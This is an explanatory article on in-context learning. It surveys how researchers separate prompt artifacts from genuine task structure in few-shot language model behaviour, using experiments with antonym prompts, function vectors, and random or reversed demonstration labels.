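# Telling prompt artifacts from task structure in few-shot language model behaviour

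## Few-shot prompts and what can be measured inside a model

A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, followed by a new case for a language model to complete. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. The model gets no further training for the task. The examples are in the prompt, and the text the model produces next counts as its answer.

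Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made few-shot prompting popular with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights), on more than two dozen datasets and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. Few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the model's input. One-shot prompts had one, and zero-shot prompts had none, only an instruction in plain language. The parameters stayed the same in all three settings, whereas fine-tuning, the older method, changes them, usually with thousands of examples of the task or more.

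Researchers call the few-shot ability in-context learning. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues say that their terms, including "learning", are neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training.

### One prompt and its parts

Here is a complete few-shot prompt:

```
hot → cold
big → small
clean →
```

The words come from an example in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), and the expected answer is "dirty". The first two lines are the demonstrations. Each has an input ("hot", "big") and a label, the output that goes with it ("cold", "small"). The last line is the query, an input whose label is missing. The arrows and line breaks are separators. An arrow separates an input from its label, and a line break ends the demonstration. The template is what remains when all the words are removed, a fixed frame that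 any other word pairs would fit.

Many prompts also open with an instruction. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a news classification prompt that begins by telling the model to sort articles into World, Sports, Business and Technology. Its template then puts "Article:" before each input and "Answer:" before each label. The antonym prompt has no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the two demonstrations alone.

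The same relation can be presented in many templates. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) by default put "Q:" before the input and "A:" before the label on the next line, with a blank line between demonstrations. They also tried 20 other templates, including one with "input:" and "output:" and one with "x:" and "f(x):". Opiełka and colleagues go further and turn the antonym task into multiple choice. In one of their demonstrations, the word "unveil" comes with four lettered options, "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", and the label is the letter d. A reader would still recognise the antonym task, but the correct continuation for the model is now a letter instead of a word.

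Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two small models ten antonym demonstrations per query. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got 64.5% right, and the more recent Qwen3-4B got 65.1%. A strict answer key probably lowers these scores, because many words have more than one reasonable opposite. When Todd and colleagues built their antonym dataset, for example, their source listed both "difficult" and "complex" as opposites of "simple". They had GPT-4 choose one answer in such cases and checked its choices by hand.

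Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on six tasks, including antonyms. They took queries that the model answered correctly after ten demonstrations and removed the demonstrations, and average accuracy fell to 5.5%. This is unsurprising because "Q: clean" followed by "A:" does not state a task, and a definition would be as sensible a reply as an opposite. The drop shows that the demonstrations matter, but it is harder to establish what they supply.

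### From the text to a probability for the next word

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Models differ in how they split text, but if each word, arrow and line break above is one token, the prompt has ten. Long or rare words often take several tokens, which complicates scoring, so Todd and colleagues kept only the 2,398 antonym pairs in which both words are single tokens.

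Nearly all the models in this field are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Both compute something from it and add the result back, so each position has a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, slightly simplified, the step at layer ℓ is:

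```
h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + a(ℓ,2) + … + a(ℓ,J)
```

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the value of the running sum at one token after layer ℓ. The MLP's output is m(ℓ), and a(ℓ,j) is the output of attention head j out of J.

Programmers usually write attention as one large operation that joins the outputs of all the heads and multiplies the result by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as letting each head work independently and summing the results. A researcher can therefore pick out one head, look at what it added, and work out what the sum would have been without it. GPT-J has 448 heads (28 layers of 16), and the largest Llama 2 model has 5,120 (80 layers of 64).

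A single head works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the vector at every position by a matrix, which extracts a smaller "value" vector from each.
2. It takes a weighted average of these values. The weights, known as the attention pattern, come from comparing the vector at the current position with the vectors at the positions it can draw on.
3. It multiplies the average by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

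On the antonym prompt, for example, a head working at the final arrow might give most of its weight to "cold" and "small", and would then add something computed from those two labels to the sum at that arrow. Another head might give its weight to "clean". The attention pattern shows where a head took its information from, but not what the information was.

The model computes its prediction of the next token from the hidden state at the final arrow. This is also the only position with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, because each position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier ones. For example, the vector at "hot" can contain nothing about "clean", which comes later.

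Before the first layer, the vector at the final arrow encodes only the arrow and, in many models, its place in the sequence. It would be the same if the surrounding words were English and French, or countries and capitals. Whatever makes "dirty" more likely than "propre" has to reach this position through the attention heads. So researchers looking for a trace of the task usually examine the last token's hidden state, layer by layer. They have to narrow the search somehow, because even a short prompt produces a lot of data. The model in the language-switching study has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its hidden states for a ten-token prompt contain about 1.3 million numbers.

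After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had only three words, and "dirty" scored 4, "clean" 2 and "cold" 1, the probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. An accuracy figure usually records only whether the right token ranked first and leaves out the rest of the distribution.

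A wrong answer can therefore arise because the hidden state lacks the necessary information, or because it contains the information in a form that the unembedding step does not turn into the right word. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, found signs of the second problem on a task with five emotion categories. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples they happened to draw. Yet the last token's hidden states kept the five categories about equally easy to separate in good runs and bad ones. Their measure of separability assumes an ideal decoder, which the model may not have, so it shows what could be extracted from the hidden state but not what the model uses. Still, the result is a good reason to treat outputs and internal measurements as separate evidence.

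### Comparing two hidden states

An activation is any set of numbers that a component of the model produces while it processes a prompt. Hidden states are activations, and so are the outputs of single heads. To find out whether two prompts put a model into similar states, a researcher records the same activation under both and compares the two vectors, most often by their cosine similarity:

```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)
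```

The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) both have length 5. Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and 24 divided by 25 is 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The table also compares u with three other vectors.

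| v | cos(u, v) | 1 − cos(u, v) | Direction relative to u = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | 0 | the same, at twice the length |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.04 | about 16 degrees away |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 1 | at a right angle |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 2 | opposite |

In the first row, the vector (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4), but their cosine is exactly 1 because cosine depends only on direction.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, with a cosine typically about 0.016 above or below zero, whereas two random arrows on a flat page can easily point in similar directions. If hidden states were random directions, even a modest cosine would be far from chance. But the hidden states of real models often share a large component whatever the text is about. That alone can produce a high cosine between two prompts, so a cosine means little without another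 to compare it with.

Ovcharov (2026) used this measure in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*. He recorded the hidden state at the position where a model gives its classification, with and without demonstrations, and calculated one minus the cosine between the two states, which he calls representation shift. On a news classification task with 11 transformers, the shift ranged from 0.109 for Gemma 3 12B to 0.610 for Granite 3.1 8B, which corresponds to angles of very roughly 27 and 67 degrees. The angle alone is not enough to identify which property of the demonstrations caused the shift, because demonstrations add more than the task, such as extra length, particular words and a repeated layout.

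### The question on the antonym prompt

A model could continue the antonym prompt with "dirty" for either of two reasons. Its hidden state at the last arrow may represent opposition, the relation between "hot" and "cold". That relation is the task structure, and rewriting the prompt as multiple choice doesn't change it. Or the answer may come from the prompt's layout or choice of words. For instance, short word pairs joined by arrows might make the model produce whatever word most often accompanies the last one, and "dirty" often accompanies "clean". An effect like this, caused by a feature that is irrelevant to the task, is a prompt artifact.

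Looking inside the model is one way to get further, but outsiders often lack the access it requires. They can read activations, or replace those from one run with those from another (activation patching), only if the developer has published the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private may let customers send and receive text, and sometimes see a few token probabilities, but not the hidden states. Even when the weights are published, running a large model takes more hardware than most university groups own. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents software and a shared computing service, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, that give researchers access to the internals of such models.

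As a result, the internal evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues studied GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2, and Opiełka and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Outsiders can run behavioural tests on closed models too, but only their developers can check whether the internal findings hold in those models.

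## What counts as a prompt artifact and what counts as task structure

Whether "dirty" comes from opposition or from the layout of the prompt depends on how the model would answer a different prompt. If it would still answer "dirty" after "Q:" and "A:" replaced the arrows, the arrows were not responsible. If it would answer "tidy" after demonstrations of synonyms, the relation between the demonstrated words affects its answer. We can therefore define both prompt artifacts and task structure by how the model's answers respond to changes in the prompt.

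### Changing the surface and changing the task

Let T be the task and x the query. Let z stand for the surface features, which are the template, the separators, the wording and anything else that the task leaves open. A prompt presents T and x with some choice of z. The definitions are:

- An artifact effect is a change in the model's behaviour when z changes and T stays fixed.
- Reliance on task structure is the appropriate change in behaviour when T changes and z stays fixed.

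The word "appropriate" is needed because a model's answer can change when the task changes and still be wrong for the new task. If the demonstrations switch from antonyms to synonyms, the answer for "clean" should change from "dirty" to something like "tidy". A change to "propre", the French for "clean", would show only that the switch affected the output.

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, used a similar pair of definitions for arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. The answer should stay at 25 if the story changes but the sum doesn't, or if the numbers change but have the same total, such as 10 and 15. They call a model less robust if its answer changes anyway, and more sensitive if its answer changes when the correct result does. Among the GPT models without instruction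 tuning (extra training to follow instructions), larger ones tended to be more sensitive but not necessarily more robust. Those models are old, but the result is still evidence that the two properties can vary separately.

A model can also show both effects at once. Suppose a researcher runs 100 queries through each of four prompts and counts how many answers are antonyms. These numbers are invented:

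| Demonstrations show | Arrow template | "Q:" and "A:" template |
|---|---|---|
| antonyms | 90 | 70 |
| synonyms | 30 | 10 |

The model gives 60 fewer antonyms when the demonstrations are switched to synonyms, whichever template is used. That is at least part of what a model that follows the task should do. It also gives 20 fewer when the template is switched, under either task, although the template has no bearing on which relation is wanted. So the behaviour is partly a prompt artifact and partly task structure.

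The arrows make this model look better on antonyms and worse on synonyms. A researcher who tried only antonym demonstrations would see 90 and 70 and conclude that arrows are the better template. Another model might have the same top row but also have 90 and 70 in the bottom row, because it produces antonyms whatever the demonstrations show.

An artifact effect can improve performance. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for instructions that avoid the task's vocabulary, its subject area and any hint of how to solve it. Some of the resulting prompts improved performance on benchmarks of mathematics, narrative reasoning and factual questions. These improvements are artifact effects by the definition above.

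Accuracy can also hide an artifact effect. If a new template turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays put while twenty answers have changed. The comparison has to be made query by query, as in the condition that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, set for classifiers:

```
f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))   for all values z and z′
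```

Here f is the classifier, and X(z) is the input as it would have been if the irrelevant feature had the value z. A collected dataset usually has only one version of each input. For example, it won't include the same review written by the same person in a different mood. With prompts, a researcher can write both versions and run them.

Some papers instead define spurious features by correlation. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) treats the meaning and intent of a prompt as its causal features, and defines spurious features as those that correlate with the model's output without causing it. This definition fits prompt formatting badly, because if changing a separator changes the model's answer, the separator is a cause of the output, even though it doesn't affect which answer is correct.

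The other half of the definition requires changing T while z stays fixed, which is hard to do exactly. Stolfo and colleagues could not change the arithmetic operation without also changing the text, so they compared the effect of changing both with the effect of changing the text alone. In the antonym prompt, replacing "cold" with "warm" likewise changes both the relation and a word. Swapping the labels, to give "hot → small" and "big → cold", keeps every word but leaves no obvious task. In practice, "z fixed" has to mean that the features under suspicion stay fixed.

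### Stable under which changes

Nobody can try every possible rewording, and Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of robustness covers only the alternative texts they had. Someone must also judge which changes should make no difference. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, and they leave that decision to the analyst. For example, using a film's genre to predict whether a review is favourable may be reasonable in one application and unacceptable in another.

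A claim that a model's behaviour is stable is incomplete without a list of the task-preserving changes tested. For example, Todd and colleagues tried 20 alternative templates that vary the markers around the input and output. A model could give the same answers under all 20 and still fail when the same task is posed as multiple choice, so the result would show stability across those templates but not across formats in general.

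Sometimes the right answer must change even though the task does not. When the antonym prompt becomes multiple choice with "dirty" as option (c), the answer changes from the word to the letter c, and it becomes b if the options are in a different order. The correct answer depends on the relation and on a rule for expressing the result:

```
correct answer = r_z( T(x) )
```

T(x) is "dirty" in both versions. The rule r_z leaves it as a word in the open-ended format and turns it into a letter in multiple choice. To look for an artifact effect, a researcher translates the letters back into words and then compares the answers. Correct behaviour across these two formats is what mathematicians call equivariant, which means that the output changes with the format in the prescribed way. An invariant output would not change at all.

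A failure in the new format is still hard to interpret. The model may have inferred that the relation was opposition and found "dirty" among the options, but failed to produce the letter beside it. That counts as an artifact effect on behaviour, but it does not show that the model failed to infer the relation.

### Hard cases

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, hold that changing "positive" and "negative" to "favourable" and "unfavourable" does not alter a sentiment task. This seems right, because each old label has exactly one new counterpart and the rule r_z can account for the renaming. Adding a third label, "neutral", does change the task T, because the correct answer for a lukewarm review changes and no renaming can undo that.

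Renaming labels can also remove information. The label "positive" indicates which property of a review to judge, whereas the digit 1 does not. This matters most when the demonstrations fit two tasks. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built such prompts in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one, every review labelled 1 is a favourable film review and every review labelled 0 is an unfavourable restaurant review, so sentiment and subject matter each predict all the labels.

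In such a case, the prompt does not determine T, and only the experimenter's intention favours one reading. Replacing the digit labels with words supplies the missing part of the task. Si and colleagues tested this on text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, with queries on which the two rules disagreed. When the labels were digits, the model followed the alternative feature, such as the length of a review, on 30.5% of queries on average. Label words that named this feature, such as "short" and "long", raised the figure by 24.4 percentage points. If the demonstrations had already settled the task, the same replacement would only rename the labels.

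The language of the answer can also be either task structure or a prompt artifact. Opiełka and colleagues presented seven relations, including translation, in three formats, including a French or Spanish version. A French answer is therefore part of the task in English–French translation, but part of the presentation when the task is antonyms. If the demonstrations pair English words with English antonyms and the model completes "clean" with "sale", the French for "dirty", it gets the relation right but the language wrong. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish this error from an unrelated answer such as "table".

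The order of the demonstrations is irrelevant to the antonym task, since two examples of the same relation show the same thing in either order. Models still react to order, and they can favour the most common label in the prompt or the latest one. Si and colleagues shuffled their demonstrations and adjusted the label probabilities to keep these effects out of their results. But order can sometimes be part of the task. Opiełka and colleagues also wrote prompts with three antonym demonstrations followed by two English–French translations, and models tended to translate the query. A human reader might well do the same, taking the most recent examples to show what is wanted now, so reversing the order could legitimately change the answer.

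Rewording an instruction is the most disputable case. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The pairs and the answer key stayed the same, but different prompts emphasised implication, contradiction or uncertainty, and this changed the models' labels. Judged by the answer key, that is an artifact effect. However, Kim and colleagues argue that a prompt can change how a model interprets the problem. A person told to watch for contradictions might also judge a borderline pair differently. One way to settle such cases is to give both wordings to people. If their answers also differ, the rewording should not count as a task-preserving change.

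Even a template can specify the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses templates such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", where {X} stands for the input. Each has a keyword that names or describes the relation. Swapping one template for the other preserves the task, but removing the keyword would change more than the layout, especially in a prompt without demonstrations.

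### Recognising a familiar task and learning a new one

A model can use demonstrations in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows from pre-training and applies what it knows. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the demonstrated pairs. They defined recognition by what it ignores:

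```
p(y | x, (x₁,y₁), …, (x_K,y_K)) = p(y | x, {x₁,…,x_K}, {y₁,…,y_K})
```

On the left, the model is given K demonstrations that show which label goes with which input, while on the right it is given only the inputs and labels, unpaired. If the two probabilities are equal, the pairing made no difference. Film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if some favourable reviews are labelled "negative". In the antonym prompt, a model could identify "hot", "big", "cold" and "small" as two pairs of opposites, however the prompt arranges them.

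Task learning depends on how the prompt pairs inputs with labels. If a prompt labels favourable reviews 7 and unfavourable reviews 3, a model needs at least some of those pairs to infer which digit stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues separated task learning from task recognition by randomising labels or replacing them with arbitrary symbols.

Later papers do not always use these terms the same way. Yang and colleagues, who look for attention heads tied to each ability, use recognition to mean only identifying the set of candidate labels, which a model could do without knowing how to choose between them. Pan and colleagues' definition also includes applying prior knowledge of the task, so a model that only recognizes the task can still get the answer right. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities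 during pre-training and found that they compete. Stronger competition was associated with worse few-shot performance, which is another reason not to treat them as one skill.

Whether recognition counts as reliance on task structure is debatable. One argument that it does is that a recognised task is still an input-output relation. The model applies this relation to new queries, and can switch from sentiment to topic when the inputs and labels in the demonstrations change. Recognition is also useful when the labels are unreliable. The smallest GPT-3 model Pan and colleagues tested, with 350 million parameters, beat random guessing by about ten points after demonstrations with random labels. It is also unclear whether learning is entirely different from recognition. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle a new mapping by relating it to concepts from pre-training, and that this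 could be "an advanced form" of recognition.

The argument against counting task recognition as reliance on structure uses reversed labels. Suppose the demonstrations consistently label favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". The relation between reviews and labels has changed but the template and words have not, so the model should reverse its answers. A model that only recognises tasks fails this test for reliance on structure, because the reviews and the labels, taken separately, are the same as before.

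Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, found that demonstrations can help in an even shallower way. They divided the gain from five demonstrations into three parts:

- Label space is the gain from answers that move into the allowed set. "Neutral" is outside it when the only options are positive and negative.
- Label format is the gain from answers that were in the allowed set but used a phrase the scoring script did not accept.
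- Discrimination is the gain from choosing the right label more often when the answers were valid both with and without demonstrations.

Across nine classification datasets and four instruction-tuned models, label space and label format accounted for much of the improvement from demonstrations. The contribution of discrimination was unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. An instruction that listed the allowed labels worked about as well as demonstrations.

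The result is a reason not to read a few-shot gain as evidence that the model learned the relation. The result is weaker evidence about recognition in general, because the prompts without demonstrations already contained task instructions, so the demonstrations could do little more to identify the task. They can add more in a prompt without an instruction, such as the antonym prompt.

Task recognition is best counted as structure only relative to particular alternative tasks. A model that answers sentiment questions after sentiment demonstrations and topic questions after topic demonstrations relies on the difference between those two tasks, but it may not distinguish ordinary from reversed sentiment. A claim about structure therefore needs to list the rival tasks, just as a claim about stability needs to list the surface changes.

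### Four claims about an internal signal

Once researchers look at activations, they can make several claims about what they find, and it is easy to slide from one to another. For the antonym prompt, the claims would be:

- **Presence:** the activations contain information about the task. For example, a classifier can tell from them whether the demonstrations showed antonyms or translations.
- **Cause:** this information drives the answer. Changing the relevant activations makes "dirty" more or less likely.
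- **Invariance:** the information has the same form across a stated set of formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.
- **Identity:** the information is about opposition, and not about some other relation that fits the same demonstrations.

Being able to read the task from a token's activation does not show that the activation can make the model perform the task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma 3 models and could identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from tokens throughout the prompt. They then copied activations from single tokens into prompts without demonstrations. Copying from the colon just before the answer often restored the task, but copying from most of the other template tokens they tried did not do so reliably. The information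 at those tokens may still contribute in combination with other positions, which copying from one token can miss.

The opposite mismatch is also possible, at least with a limited reading method. Nadaf added vectors derived from few-shot prompts to the hidden states of six models, and tested 12 tasks on each. He also applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate hidden states, a technique called the logit lens, to check whether the right answer could already be read from them. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the added vector worked by his criterion although the lens could not recover the answer at any layer. A small neural network trained as a decoder recovered it in five of those ten, so the logit lens can miss an answer that is present. Nadaf looked for the answer in runs without the added vector, which is a narrower test than checking whether the vector itself contains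 information about the task.

A signal can also be causally important within one way of presenting a task without being a general representation of that task. Opiełka and colleagues built function vectors from the attention heads with the largest causal effect on few-shot answers. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. A different set of heads responded more consistently to the relation across formats, but they could not get the model to do the task in a prompt without demonstrations. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extracted function vectors from demonstrations and from written instructions for the same tasks. They found distinct representations, with only some of the attention heads in common.

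Identity is the easiest of the four to take for granted, because researchers usually name a vector after the task in the prompts it came from. The forum post *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check* describes a case where the name was wrong. The demonstrations moved months forward by a fixed number, such as March to June for a shift of three. When the prompts used only a few different months, the resulting vectors were almost identical across separate samples of prompts, and adding them to Llama 3.2 3B tripled its average accuracy. Yet the model mostly answered with a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift. That answer is often correct for a shift of one month, which raised the average. The post covers one model and one family of tasks, but one counterexample is enough to show that a vector can be stable and causally effective and still encode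 a different task from the one it is named after.

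## Why the same answers can come from different rules

A score can rise when a wrong rule agrees with the right one on enough of the test questions, as happened with the month-shift vectors. Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination, meaning that the available data fit more than one theory. With a few-shot prompt, the data are the model's answers and the theories are the rules that could have produced them.

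A rule, in this sense, assigns an answer to every possible query. A model follows a rule if its answers depend on the features the rule uses, such as the opposition between two words. (Two models can follow the same rule and compute it differently inside, which is a separate question.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. A test yields the model's answers to a limited number of queries.
2. A rule also assigns answers to queries outside the test.
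3. Different rules can assign the same answers to every query in the test.
4. In that case, a model would produce the same results whichever of those rules it followed.
5. Therefore the results cannot show which of them it follows.

A rival rule can always be constructed, for example by adding an exception to the antonym rule for one word that nobody tested. That rival can be ignored, because nothing in a model's training would produce it. The argument matters in practice only when the rival is a rule that a language model could plausibly have learned. Word association is a good candidate, since pre-training rewards a model for predicting which words occur together. It agrees with the antonym rule on "clean", but for the query "high" it might give "school" instead of "low".

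Sometimes the demonstrations also fit both rules, as in the underspecified prompts of Si and colleagues. A test can then show which rule the model follows, but it cannot show that following the other rule would be a mistake.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a researcher has 100 reviews. In 90 of them, an exclamation mark agrees with the sentiment: favourable reviews have one and unfavourable reviews don't. In the remaining 10 it is the other way round. One model follows sentiment with 90% accuracy, and its errors fall evenly across the reviews. Another answers "positive" whenever there is an exclamation mark and "negative" otherwise. The numbers of right answers are:

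| Model | 90 reviews where mark and sentiment agree | 10 reviews where they disagree | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows sentiment | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Follows the exclamation mark | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The 10 reviews in the middle column are conflict items, meaning test inputs on which two candidate rules give different answers. The two models answer all 10 differently, although their overall scores are equal. A researcher who discarded these reviews as oddities would conclude that the model following the exclamation mark was better.

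The tie depends on how common conflict items are. If q is their share of the test, then:

```
accuracy = (1 − q) × (accuracy where the rules agree) + q × (accuracy on conflict items)
```

With q = 0.1, both models score 0.9. With q = 0.5, the model that follows sentiment still scores 0.9, but the other scores only 0.5. Real test sets tend to contain few conflict items for any strong cue, so researchers usually have to select or write them.

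Ten conflict items are enough to tell a score of 9 from a score of 0, but too few to measure anything in between. A model that gets half of all such items right would score 3 or lower, or 7 or higher, on about a third of samples of ten. A middling score is also hard to interpret, because it might come from a model that weighs both cues, one that follows the mark only in short reviews, or one that guesses. The other 90 reviews help identify guessing, because a model that guessed would get only about 45 of them right.

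### Random labels

Changing the labels in the demonstrations is a way to create conflict on purpose. For a favourable review, three simple rules predict the following answers:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Usual meaning of the labels | Demonstrated pairing | Most frequent label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, in equal numbers | positive | positive | tie |
| random | positive | no consistent answer | whichever came up more often |
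| reversed, in equal numbers | positive | negative | tie |
| "negative" every time | positive | negative | negative |
| 7 for favourable, 3 for unfavourable, in equal numbers | no answer | 7 | tie |

An ordinary few-shot test uses correct labels, so it cannot distinguish a model that uses the pairing of inputs and labels in the demonstrations from one that relies on what "positive" usually means. If every demonstration is labelled "negative", the test cannot distinguish a model that uses the pairing from one that repeats the most frequent label, because "always answer negative" fits every demonstration.

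The best-known experiment with random labels comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six models 16 demonstrations each, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They tested each model with two scoring methods, so they counted 12 models in total. Direct scoring compares the probability of each label given the input, while channel scoring compares the probability of the input given each label. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

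Other changes lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstrated inputs with unrelated sentences, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their comparisons. When they replaced the labels with random English words, it fell by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring but by at most 2 under channel scoring. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the set of labels, the kind of input and the format, and that the models get the relation between inputs and labels from a source other than the demonstrations.

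The small losses are less informative than they seem, because random labels can only lower a score that was above chance. Min and colleagues note that, under direct scoring, GPT-2, GPT-J and a model with 6.7 billion parameters did not clearly beat guessing on many classification datasets. Random labels also don't consistently support a different rule. With two labels, about half the demonstrations are still correct, so they would provide noisy evidence for the usual rule to a model that used the pairing of inputs and labels.

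Labels that are always wrong make a stronger test. On a dataset with two labels, they consistently reverse the two. Min and colleagues tried this on nine datasets, some with more than two labels, and scored the answers against the true labels. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts, kept 92% of its improvement from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice, but its classification performance dropped by nearly 10%. So these models mostly kept applying the usual meaning of the labels.

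*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It models pre-training text as a mixture of many hidden tasks and proves that, in this setting, a model can learn the tasks efficiently from examples in a prompt, more by identifying a familiar task than by learning a new one. Identifying a task in this way does not require correct labels. The proof depends on the assumed mixture, so it offers a possible explanation for the random-label result but does not show that GPT-3 works this way.

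Later experiments made the pairing of inputs with labels look more important. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, cites Yoo and colleagues (2022) and Kossen and colleagues (2023) as finding that this pairing matters under the right conditions. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, repeated the experiment on 16 of Min and colleagues' datasets. They used seven newer models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including transformers, state-space models (which update a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads) and hybrids of the two. The share of correct labels affected the performance of all seven. When a quarter or fewer of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations made performance worse.

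### Reversed labels

With reversed labels, the demonstrated rule and the usual rule give different answers to every query. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that Wei and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 could eventually adopt such a reversal, while smaller models could not. It also quotes Kossen and colleagues, who concluded that what a model learned about labels in pre-training has a lasting effect that demonstrations cannot overcome.

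Krishna Kumar tested whether small, openly available models can make the switch. He used eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, eight classification datasets, and one, two, four or eight demonstrations. His main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero. He takes this as decisive evidence that a few demonstrations cannot override the meaning of a label in models of this size.

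The override rate of zero follows from the paper's definition, which counts an answer only if it equals both the true label and the reversed label. No answer can equal both, because the reversal changes every label in the two-label and three-label tasks. In a two-label task, for example, if the true label is "positive", the reversed label is "negative". A model that adopted the reversed rule perfectly would therefore get an override rate of zero, and so would a model that ignored it.

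The abstract and introduction describe the measure differently, as the share of answers that are correct under the reversed labels. That quantity is meaningful, and the paper reports it under the name "prompt alignment". These are the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with eight demonstrations, on the five datasets with two labels:

| Dataset | Correct demonstrations: accuracy | Reversed demonstrations: answers matching the true label | Reversed demonstrations: answers matching the reversed label |
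|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 64.6 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |

Each answer matches exactly one of two labels, so the last two columns add up to 100 in every row. Every answer therefore fits one of the rules, although the paper says the answers satisfy neither. On the film reviews, the answers were split almost evenly between the rules. Random guessing would give about the same 52% average, but so could a model that adopted the reversal in some prompts and rejected it in others. Krishna Kumar drew five sets of demonstrations, so separate results for each set could help distinguish these cases.

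His data support the weaker conclusion that, with up to eight demonstrations, this model did not reliably adopt the reversed rule. On QQP it mostly kept the usual rule. It also did not adopt the reversed rule on the datasets with more labels. On SNLI, a three-label dataset about whether one sentence implies another, only 23.8% of its answers matched the reversed label, below the third expected from guessing.

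But the reversed demonstrations lowered scores on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points when there was one demonstration, and by more than 40 points when there were eight. The prompt also kept its opening instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which explicitly stated the usual rule. Some of the model's apparent inability to learn the reversed rule may come from following that instruction.

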